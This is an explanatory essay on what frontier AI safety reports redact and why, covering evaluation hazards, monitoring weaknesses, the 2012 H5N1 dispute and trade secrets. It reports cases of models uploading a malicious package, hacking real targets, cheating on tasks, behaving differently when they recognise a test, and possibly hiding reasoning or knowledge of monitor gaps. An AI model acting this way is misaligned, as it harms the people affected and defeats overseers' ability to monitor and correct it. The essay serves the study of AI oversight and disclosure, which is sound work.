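# What public AI safety reports leave out: redaction, security and outside assessment

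## What are these reports, and how does detail go missing from them?

In public AI safety reports, the companies that build the most capable AI models describe the dangers they tested for, what they found, and why they think it acceptable to release a model or keep using it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish these reports. They cover severe dangers, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI models that act against the people who run them. The companies write about their own products, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it. They keep some details out of the public versions because those details would help attackers or competitors, and other details are missing because nobody thought to include them.

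### Four kinds of document

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card or model report, with a new model. Their own staff write it, and it supports the decision to release. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the form to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document to accompany a trained model, covering its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Samadi compared eight release documents from the four companies above and found that the newer ones are more like arguments that the release is justified. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long. Google DeepMind split its argument for Gemini 3 Pro across three documents, so anyone who reads only the short model card misses most of it. Cards also change after publication. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude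 Fable 5 because the opening summary gave the alignment risk (roughly, the risk from a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low" and the body gave it as "very low".

A safety framework is the developer's standing policy behind the cards. In it, the developer names the severe risks it will test for and sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards or some other decision. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in under five months, so a reader checking a claim against the policy has to know which version applied. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the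 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

A risk report covers a whole company's models and precautions on a given date. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the current policy, opens with a table of four risks. For each risk, the table describes the threat, what the models can do and the safeguards around them, then gives a risk level such as "very low". Since system cards come only with releases, a risk report may be the only public account of a model the company hasn't released. The August 2026 report included such a model, "Model 2", which Anthropic said it did not intend to release, according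 to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In an external review, a person or body outside the developer reads non-public material and reports on it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025. It received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Reviews tend to come late, so the public may have little beyond the developer's own account on the day a model comes out. METR published its assessment of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, a month after the date on the version it had read (METR, 2026), and its review of one section of the February Risk Report on 8 May (METR, 2026).

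The reviewer also has no veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic commits to a full external review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits a great deal. The Trust made no request for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

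### From a test to a decision

All of these documents rely on dangerous-capability evaluations. Testers start from a risk, such as a novice making a weapon with a model's help. They devise a task that stands in for the risk, run the model on it and record a score. The developer compares the score with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, or hold it back. For weapons risks, testers want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

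The August 2026 report makes most of its numbers public for one risk, that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up beyond anyone's ability to keep pace. Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. One of its tests is CoBench. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), describes it as a set of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, scored by the share a model can trace to their root cause. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, the earlier Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic set 85% as the mark for a model that could fully replace its research staff. Based on this and other evidence, it concluded that no model had crossed the threshold, so the protections it plans to have ready by that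 point were not yet due.

Leaving out any one of these details makes the rest hard to interpret. A reader who knew the 62.8% but not the 85% could not tell whether Model 2 was close. Anthropic also excluded problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and a reader who did not know that would wrongly conclude that the model fails on nearly half of the company's research problems. The 85% is itself a judgement call, because the evidence did not settle what the figure should be.

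Scores are also less certain than they look. Samadi cites the system card for o1, in which OpenAI cautioned that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability, and that it had tested a near-final version of the model. Sometimes the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but released it with the stronger protections anyway.

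### Five ways for detail to go missing

A redaction is text or data that a developer removes from the public version of a document, leaving a mark to show the removal. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", and a footnote to the heading gives the reason as "public safety considerations". A similar footnote appears in the list of controls that protect model weights, the files of numbers that someone would need to steal to run the model themselves.

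Sometimes a developer replaces a withheld detail with a less specific statement. In the August report, for example, Anthropic said publicly that its monitoring of internal model use had weaknesses but gave the specifics only in the unredacted version. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this reasonable but also a notable gap in transparency.

When a report is published late, readers lack its detail only for a time, but that may be when they need it. Anthropic said the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 was due "shortly after the launch" of the model, so customers could use the model before they could read the argument for its safety.

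A developer can also share material with selected readers only. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) mentions documents on how it ruled out a threshold for autonomous AI, which it "shared with METR" but left out of the report. This practice often overlaps with redaction. Anthropic said in its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview that it had cut some text, and that its technical employees could see the cuts and some external reviewers would. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version containing five passages that the public one lacks, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions.

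The hardest case for an outsider is the unmarked omission, where a report leaves out relevant information, intentionally or not, with no sign to the reader that it exists. Anthropic's February report omitted a gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on that traffic, and about 50,000 people had access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic wrote in August that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic describes the gap as a discovery, so it may not have known about the gap when it wrote the February report.

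How much a missing detail matters depends on whether it is material, meaning that it could change a competent reader's view of the report's conclusion. The contractor platforms were clearly material, because Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" once it took them into account. METR (2026) lists materiality among its four criteria for judging redactions, along with their scope, the stated justification, and the balance between the developer's interests and the public's. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" when someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The company's own leadership, its board or the Trust decides whether a report meets that description.

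### The same blank for good and bad reasons

A reader of item 7.7 sees only a heading and a footnote, and cannot tell from them whether the appendix contains instructions for getting around a safeguard or an admission that the safeguard barely works. One passage could contain both, since a description of a serious weakness is useful to an attacker and also bears directly on whether the risk is "very low". Anthropic has committed to disclosing the existence of every redaction and aims to give a brief reason, though it concedes that the reason will often be "very high-level". Outsiders cannot check the reason against the redacted text.

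Inconsistent numbering can lead outsiders to suspect that something was removed from a report. In the February report, Anthropic twice refers readers to "Appendix 7.12" for more on the security of model weights, but the public appendices stop at 7.9 and the subject comes up in 7.8. The contents page also jumps from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. Both are probably leftovers from editing, but nobody outside the company can be sure. A promise to mark every cut helps only readers who believe the company kept it. Mowshowitz came away from the August report with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

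### Who reads the reports, and what they need to check

To judge whether the evidence supports a report's conclusion, safety researchers need to know how a test was set up and preferably see the raw record. In September 2026 Anthropic published the transcript of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic pointed out that the environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. The company released the transcript "so others can build on our analysis". Researchers can use it to check and dispute Anthropic's interpretation of what the model believed, whereas with only a summary they could accept or reject that interpretation but not check it.

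Officials ask about scope and responsibility. On 10 August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three cases in which its models had hacked unsuspecting companies. They complained that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar said Anthropic still had not explained which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Anthropic could answer these questions without giving technical details that would help an intruder, except possibly in response to a request for the task prompts and the models' reasoning.

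Journalists compare what a company says now with what it said before. The Next Web could present the contractor gap as a correction to an earlier safety verdict because it read August's report alongside February's. The outlet also named steps it thought would settle the remaining doubts, including an outside audit and publishing, in some form, an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full.

Customers have a narrower concern about how far the developer's precautions cover their own use. According to the February report, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for models deployed to outside users, beyond whatever those users or independent researchers chose to report. A bank or ministry that lets a model write code would need this information more than most of the test scores, because it means any such monitoring is up to the customer.

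Other developers read these reports to find out whether they have the same fault. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to prompt them to check. According to The Next Web, it published the mechanism in the contractor case, where a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking filters and the logging, so nobody could find misuse later without going back to the raw transcripts. That detail tells an engineer at another company where to look. Anthropic had closed the gap in April, so by August the explanation was probably of little use to an attacker.

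## Which evaluation details could help someone cause harm?

Some details in a safety report are directly useful to an attacker, such as a laboratory method or working code. Others reveal weaknesses in the developer's defences. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers train their models on text from the internet, and the test no longer measures what a model can do if the model has already seen the questions. The harm may last a few weeks or several decades, so a good reason for cutting one kind of detail may not justify cutting another.

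### Biological and chemical tests

To test whether a model could help make a weapon, experts write questions about the steps a weapon-maker would have to get right. The better the questions, the more the answer key resembles a set of instructions. Publishing a high-scoring answer from the model is just as risky, because the graders have confirmed that it is correct. Even a question alone can hint at which step the experts consider the bottleneck. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, classifies as hazardous any detailed information on acquiring these weapons, on the critical parts of an attack, or on particular pathogens if it is not widely known.

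Defenders may have no good countermeasure to a leak of this kind for decades. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a study of when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, points out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against and that HIV still had no vaccine at the time.

But a reader can judge the developer's conclusion without most of this material. They need the number of questions, the scoring method, the results of human experts on the same test, and the score that would have worried the developer. A description of the assumed attacker is also safe to publish, because it lets readers dispute the developer's assumptions without helping anyone build a weapon. In its February report, Anthropic based its assessment of known weapons on individuals or small groups with limited resources, and its assessment of novel weapons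 on moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing.

### Software flaws and working exploits

In cybersecurity tests, a model looks for flaws in software and tries to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. If people are using the software and its maker has not yet fixed the flaw, publishing a working exploit gives readers an attack they can run without a laboratory and perhaps without much skill.

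This danger usually fades quickly. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix (a "patch"), and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe note that makers can often write a patch within weeks and that much software then updates itself over the internet. Aaron Gokaslan, whom they interviewed, put the usual delay before publication at around one month. Some danger usually remains because some users never install the patch. Still, a developer that finds a flaw during testing has a strong reason to leave it out of the system card on release day, and that reason is much weaker a few months later.

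In the meantime, a developer can publish results. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named the cybersecurity tests it had run, including one called Firefox 147 after a version of the web browser, and reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Counts are also safe to publish, because they can show how often a problem arose without explaining how to attack anyone. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times in July 2026, and in ten of those runs a model took action against real targets on the live internet.

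### Ways around the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising requests so that a model gives help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests. Publishing one could help many people cause harm, because anyone with an account can copy it. A detailed description of the safeguards carries some of the same risk, because someone who knows how a detection system works can sometimes use that knowledge to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability. This risk is one reason Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) in redacted form. The company kept "information that could enable threat actors" for the internal version, along with proprietary information and unfinished analyses.

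A developer that learns of a jailbreak can often block it on its own servers fairly quickly. The jailbreak can still be dangerous after that, because it may work on a competitor's model or on a model whose weights anyone can download. Later fixes to a downloadable model don't reach the copies people already have.

In the February report, Anthropic described the kinds of defences it used, including classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report jailbreaks), manual vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers, and a search for universal jailbreaks already in wide circulation. A developer could safely add how many jailbreaks its testers found, how many hours they needed and how long each repair took. Developers have the least reason to withhold information about a jailbreak that already circulates openly, because attackers have it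 and hiding its existence mainly misleads customers.

### Weak points in monitoring and weight security

An intruder or a dishonest employee can learn from a description of a monitoring gap where nobody is looking. So could an AI model, if it had read the description and had aims its developer did not intend. The description stays dangerous until the developer closes the gap. Details of how a developer secures model weights can help a thief decide how to steal them. Even a brief weakness in that security can lead to permanent damage, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

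*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows how much a developer can publish about the security of its model weights. It lists ten controls, such as two-person approval for access and hardware security keys. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. The company also said the protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. For most readers, this description of the attackers is more informative than the missing caveats would be. It might encourage a foreign intelligence service, but it would not reveal how to get in.

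### Questions that models can learn

Test questions may need protection even if they are harmless in themselves. A model that trains on the questions and answers can later recall them and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem researchers call contamination.

Tests of behaviour can also fail because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For the August report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any means, then gave it coding tasks. In the result thezvi quotes, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating, often reasoning that this was the behaviour being tested for. The version without that training showed no significant change. A published test could give a model the same kind of cue, even if its answers were kept private.

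Developers try to filter such material out of their training data, with mixed success. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of the August report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web, one criticism was that a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed and some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. If a company publishes its test questions, it is even less likely to keep them out of other developers' training data.

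Test questions that a model has learned remain unreliable for testing that model. The developer can write new ones, but the new scores won't be cleanly comparable with older ones. It can publish the format, the number of questions, the scoring rules and a few questions it no longer uses. It can also publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the hidden file, to show later that nobody changed the test.

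| Kind of detail | How publication does harm | How long the danger lasts | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical questions and answers | Gives a weapon-maker steps that experts have checked | Possibly decades | Number and kind of questions, scoring, human baseline, threshold, assumed attacker |
| Unpatched flaws and working exploits | Gives an intruder a finished attack | Usually weeks or months, until most users have the patch | Names of tests, number of runs, success rates, comparison with other models; the flaw itself after the patch |
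| Methods of defeating safeguards | Lets anyone with an account copy the method | Until the developer fixes it, and longer on other models | Kinds of safeguard, number of jailbreaks found, testers' hours, time to repair |
| Weak points in monitoring | Shows an intruder, insider or model where nobody is looking | Until the developer closes the gap | The existence of weaknesses, their effect on the risk level, progress on repairs |
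| Weak points in weight security | Helps a thief choose a route | Until the developer closes the gap; a theft is permanent | List of controls, assumed attacker, number of caveats withheld |
| Test questions | Lets a model learn the answers or recognise the test | Permanent for those questions | Format, number, scoring rules, retired examples |

### A test for withholding

A detail can belong to one of these categories without being dangerous. A laboratory fact may already be in textbooks, and a weakness may be impossible for an attacker to reach. Before cutting a detail, a developer should be able to show that it adds uplift beyond public sources, that some plausible actor could use it, and that a less specific statement would serve the reader about as well.

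Attackers may already have the information, either because they can work it out themselves or because they share it with one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and the more likely it is, the less harm publication does. They reject two common excuses for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the existing literature already contains most of it. Every researcher could make these excuses, and the small additions would add up, so they want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. Rejecting the second excuse is in tension with judging a detail by comparing it to public sources. A developer can still respect the purpose of that rejection by checking whether the detail is already public in an equally usable form, and ignoring fragments that an attacker would still have to find and assemble.

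The risk from publishing a detail depends partly on who reads it, because most people can't use most technical information. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A developer should be able to say who is in that zone for a given detail. Capable AI models make this harder to judge, because a novice can ask one to explain a text they couldn't otherwise understand.

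The last condition protects the reader. If a competent reader would judge the conclusion the same way with a general statement in place of the detail, the reader loses little. Otherwise, the detail is material. The developer may still have to keep it from the public, but then needs some other way for an outsider to check it.

A developer should clearly leave out a model's full answer to a question about a laboratory procedure for a dangerous pathogen. The answer may bring together steps that are otherwise hard to find, and a person with some training could follow them. Readers can judge the risk level almost as well from the score, the kind of procedure and the difficulty of the question.

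Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the August report, and it is a hard case. Claude's review put the incident among the most informative about model alignment and argued that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. Without one, it wrote, "the public record is poorer for its absence", as The Next Web reported. If the incident revealed a way for a model to get past its controls, a later model that read the details could use them, and Anthropic would be right to remove them. It could still have told readers roughly what the model did, how staff found out and what they changed. Outsiders can't check whether even that much would have been dangerous. Claude's opinion carries some weight because it could assess the incident, but it is Anthropic's own product, a conflict of interest it named at the start of its review. Anthropic may have had good reason to cut the details, but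 the case for cutting the whole incident looks weaker, particularly since Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Applying such a test well requires knowing what attackers have and can do, and scientists often don't know this. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a paper on a modified mousepox virus whose authors and editors lacked the classified information about smallpox that would have helped them judge the danger. In 2011 the US government asked people with security clearances a similar question.

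Two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts before *Science* and *Nature* published them. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes.

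In December 2011 all 23 members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted to recommend redacting two H5N1 studies. The journals would print the general conclusions but omit "the methodological and other details that could enable replication", according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board also asked for more text on the purpose of the research and the safety precautions. CIDRAP News reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that people involved in the case called the request a first. The journals and authors agreed, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for sharing the missing details with scientists who needed them.

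Some virologists objected at once. Zimmer quoted one in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* who complained that the recommendations had "no scientific basis", since nobody could conclude from results in ferrets that the mutations would affect spread among people. Some of the information was also already public. Fouchier had presented the work at a conference in Malta in September, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that the mutations in his virus all occurred in natural strains, though not all in the same one.

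The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then the researchers had supplied further data and rewritten their manuscripts, and 22 scientists and health officials had called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization. This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority gave its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Countries whose cooperation the United States needed might also resent the country for withholding health information.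 The majority still warned that any additional information enabling someone to build such a virus should stay out of Fouchier's paper.

The six dissenters judged the same manuscript to be "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefit to public health. Natural strains might evolve along other paths, so officials who focused on the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

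A practical problem had also weakened the case for redaction. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The full board still considered such a mechanism essential. On 20 April the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that he and the health secretary agreed to full publication, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*.

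Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, also attacked the process, accusing NIH of slanting the meeting's agenda towards publication and calling the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless". Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, denied this, saying that members had received the draft agenda in advance, that she had no record of any comment from him, and that many colleagues had found the briefing thorough. CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre that Osterholm directs, reported both sides' arguments in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm also worried about accidents. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts his belief that H1N1 flu, which reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence, had leaked from a Russian laboratory. Each new laboratory that repeated the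 H5N1 work would add to the chance of another leak.

AI developers have an easier task than virologists in one respect. Virologists publish methods for others to repeat and build on, so cutting the method removes much of a paper's value. Readers of a system card mostly want to know whether its conclusion holds, and one qualified outsider with the full text can help check that for everyone else. Developers would still need a channel for sharing the full text, of the kind the US government failed to set up in 2012. Even then, the 12 to 6 vote suggests that experts who read the same text may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

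### Should security depend on secrecy at all?

Many computer-security specialists distrust any system that is safe only while its workings are secret. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic statement of this view in his 1883 rules for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. Armies could expect the enemy to capture equipment and people, and they could replace a key in moments, while a new cipher meant re-equipping everyone. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

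Modern versions add that when a company hides its flaws, they are less likely to be fixed, because fewer people look for them and the company feels less pressure to act. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued along these lines for open-source software. Anyone can read its code, so flaws are hard to hide, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. On this view, an AI developer that hides the design of its safeguards will probably fail to keep it secret, because employees, contractors and reviewers all learn how the safeguards work. In the meantime, the developer loses the help of outsiders who might have found faults before the design leaked.

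In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, and called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. OpenAI's critics borrowed from the same field. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model it had built to generate fake news, arguing that attackers could easily make their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that both sides had taken too much from computer security.

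Some argue that openness helps most where defenders can repair the fault cheaply and everywhere at once. Software faults often meet that condition, but many others don't. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that the only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, and few landlords will replace all their locks to do that. A published method for altering a pathogen may have no remedy at all. Swire made a similar exception for armies, which don't publish the location of their minefields because they have little to learn from outsiders.

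AI safeguards differ in how quickly they can be fixed. A classifier on the developer's own servers is like a website in that a fix takes effect for everyone at once, so Kerckhoffs's principle applies fairly well. The developer should assume that attackers will learn the general design and be willing to describe it, but can keep a specific jailbreak secret until it is blocked. A weakness in how the model itself works may require new training to repair, so it may have to stay secret longer. The principle is no reason to publish a weapon recipe, because a recipe is not part of any defence.

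### The monitoring weaknesses of August 2026

A harder example is the set of weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring that the company left out of its public August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company omitted them to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Biosecurity experts worry about human readers, but this reason also covers AI models, which might find the text in a web search, or absorb it in training and later work inside Anthropic under the same monitors.

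Anthropic offered some evidence that the text would give a model new information. It asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, and they did not mention the ones it had in mind, according to the passage thezvi quotes. This is close to a direct measurement of uplift, and most redactions come with no similar evidence. But a model that intended to use a weakness would have good reason not to name it, so the result depends on Anthropic's separate argument that its current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Mowshowitz thinks that argument is probably right for now, though he doubts some of the evidence for it.

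Publishing the text and filtering it out of the training data would be a poor substitute for redaction. Claude's review had found that Anthropic's exclusion mechanism failed repeatedly, and other developers could still train on the text. Under the uplift test, the company therefore had a good case for withholding the specifics. A less specific statement only partly helps readers, who learn that weaknesses exist but not how serious they are.

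Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic removed the weaknesses. He suggests having Model 2 and the company's best people look for ways to switch off the monitors until they can find no more, and giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of inspection. The second idea follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Anthropic could publish the design in full, because a model given it still couldn't predict which outputs the monitors would check.

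Once Anthropic has fixed a weakness, it has little security reason to keep the description secret, unless the same weakness remains in another system. Some of the withheld text may describe weaknesses that no longer exist, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its offline monitoring, which checks records of model use after the event.

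## Should commercial secrecy count as a reason?

Developers also cut proprietary information, as Anthropic did in its AI Safety Level 3 report, because they are worried about competitors. Publishing it would mostly cost them money, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for redaction than security, but it is still a reason. METR has accepted some commercial redactions in its reviews, and US law treats a company's secrets as its property.

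### What counts as a trade secret

The legal scholar Julius Hattingh explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that almost any information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. First, it must not be public knowledge, and the company must keep it secret, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements. Second, it must be commercially valuable because it is secret, so that a competitor who learned it would reduce the company's advantage. The company loses trade secret protection if it tells anyone who has no duty to keep the secret.

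Model weights and algorithms clearly qualify as trade secrets. Hattingh's list also includes training data, the amount of computing power used, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. A test procedure can qualify if competitors would benefit from copying it. The mere fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability can also qualify. Anthropic chose to tell the public about its unreleased Model 2. Another company could have treated such a model's existence as a trade secret, and readers would have had no reason to ask about it.

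Hattingh's *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) argues that general statements are harder to claim as trade secrets than specific instructions, because they give competitors less to copy. It discusses a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He found that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that he ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional.

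Most trade secret claims never reach a judge. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report on large price increases but lets them mark parts of their reports as trade secrets. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), manufacturers had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020. Their trade association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. The state may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but it had published none of the claimed information. Its lawyer said the association's lawsuit may have influenced this.

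### The developers' case

xAI argued that the California law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it builds its models, as Law360 reported in *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A method that costs a great deal to develop may cost very little to copy. The chemical company Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to regulators about its pesticides. A trial court held that rules letting other companies rely on the data gave them a "free ride". If a developer expects competitors to copy its work immediately, it has less reason to pay for it, and that includes work on better safety tests.

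A small disclosure can also become more revealing when combined with what a competitor already knows. Cigarette makers had analysed the chemistry of one another's products but could not recreate the recipes. In a lawsuit over a Massachusetts disclosure law, they argued that these analyses would be much more useful to a competitor who also had a ranked list of ingredients, and the state did not dispute this. An AI company could similarly combine a competitor's published training details with what it learns by querying that competitor's model.

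A duty to reveal everything may also lead companies to write less down. An honest risk assessment depends on staff recording their doubts, near misses and disagreements. If they expected competitors and opposing lawyers to read every memo, they might raise their doubts only in conversation, and an external reviewer with full access would find less in the files. The evidence from other industries is indirect and mixed. Some tobacco companies responded to earlier disclosure rules by withdrawing products or changing recipes. Monsanto, however, continued to expand its research and submit data after Congress opened most pesticide safety data to the public in 1978. Neither example involves internal memos, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be in AI. A duty to publish a few specified facts would give staff much less reason for caution than a duty to publish everything.

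The public can also benefit when a competitor copies a better test for dangerous capabilities, because more models are then tested with it. The 1978 pesticide law protected the incentive to do research without relying entirely on secrecy. It gave a company ten years of exclusive use of its data on new active ingredients, and competitors who relied on most other data within 15 years of its submission had to offer compensation. A similar arrangement might reward AI developers for inventing safety tests and sharing them.

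### The critics' case

Hattingh's main objection is that even when a developer acts in good faith, a legitimate trade secret can also be the fact readers need to judge a catastrophic risk. He imagines a new, highly efficient test that a competitor could reproduce from its basic premise. The developer might lawfully redact the entire procedure. Readers would then know that the model had passed, but could not judge whether the test would have detected the danger.

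He also expects companies to claim too much. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after someone sues, so until then a company has a strong incentive to treat a doubtful claim as valid. A developer with an embarrassing test result could probably find some commercial reason to hide it. The thousands of claims drug companies have made in Oregon are consistent with this worry but do not prove it, because the companies may really have that many secrets.

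Hattingh does not deny that AI companies have valuable secrets, and he proposes legal amendments that would let the public interest override some secrecy claims and let the state contest them. He goes further, saying that outsiders may sometimes need "deep access" to databases or model weights. That is a reason to give qualified reviewers access, but a poor reason to publish weights, because thieves and competitors could use them too.

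Security redactions protect the public, including the report's readers, whereas commercial redactions protect the company's advantage and leave readers less certain about a risk to themselves. Readers can reasonably accept this if the missing detail would not change their view of the conclusion. If it would, commercial value alone should not be enough to keep the detail from everyone outside the company.

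### When training methods are safety evidence

The conflict is sharpest over training, because many of the facts that would help a competitor also affect how much a safety test is worth. Hattingh gives the example of training data. Knowing its sources helps outsiders estimate whether the model has already seen the test questions and assess the risk of data poisoning, where someone plants material that makes a model behave unsafely in certain circumstances.

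Training also affects whether anyone can trust a model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers search these for signs of deception or cheating. If a developer penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat without mentioning it. Reasoning that showed no signs of cheating would be good evidence of honesty if the developer had never scored the reasoning in training, but much weaker evidence if it had.

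In the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, the model makes statements about being in a simulation. To decide how far to take them at face value, outsiders would want to know whether training had rewarded the model for writing such things, which they cannot learn from the transcript alone.

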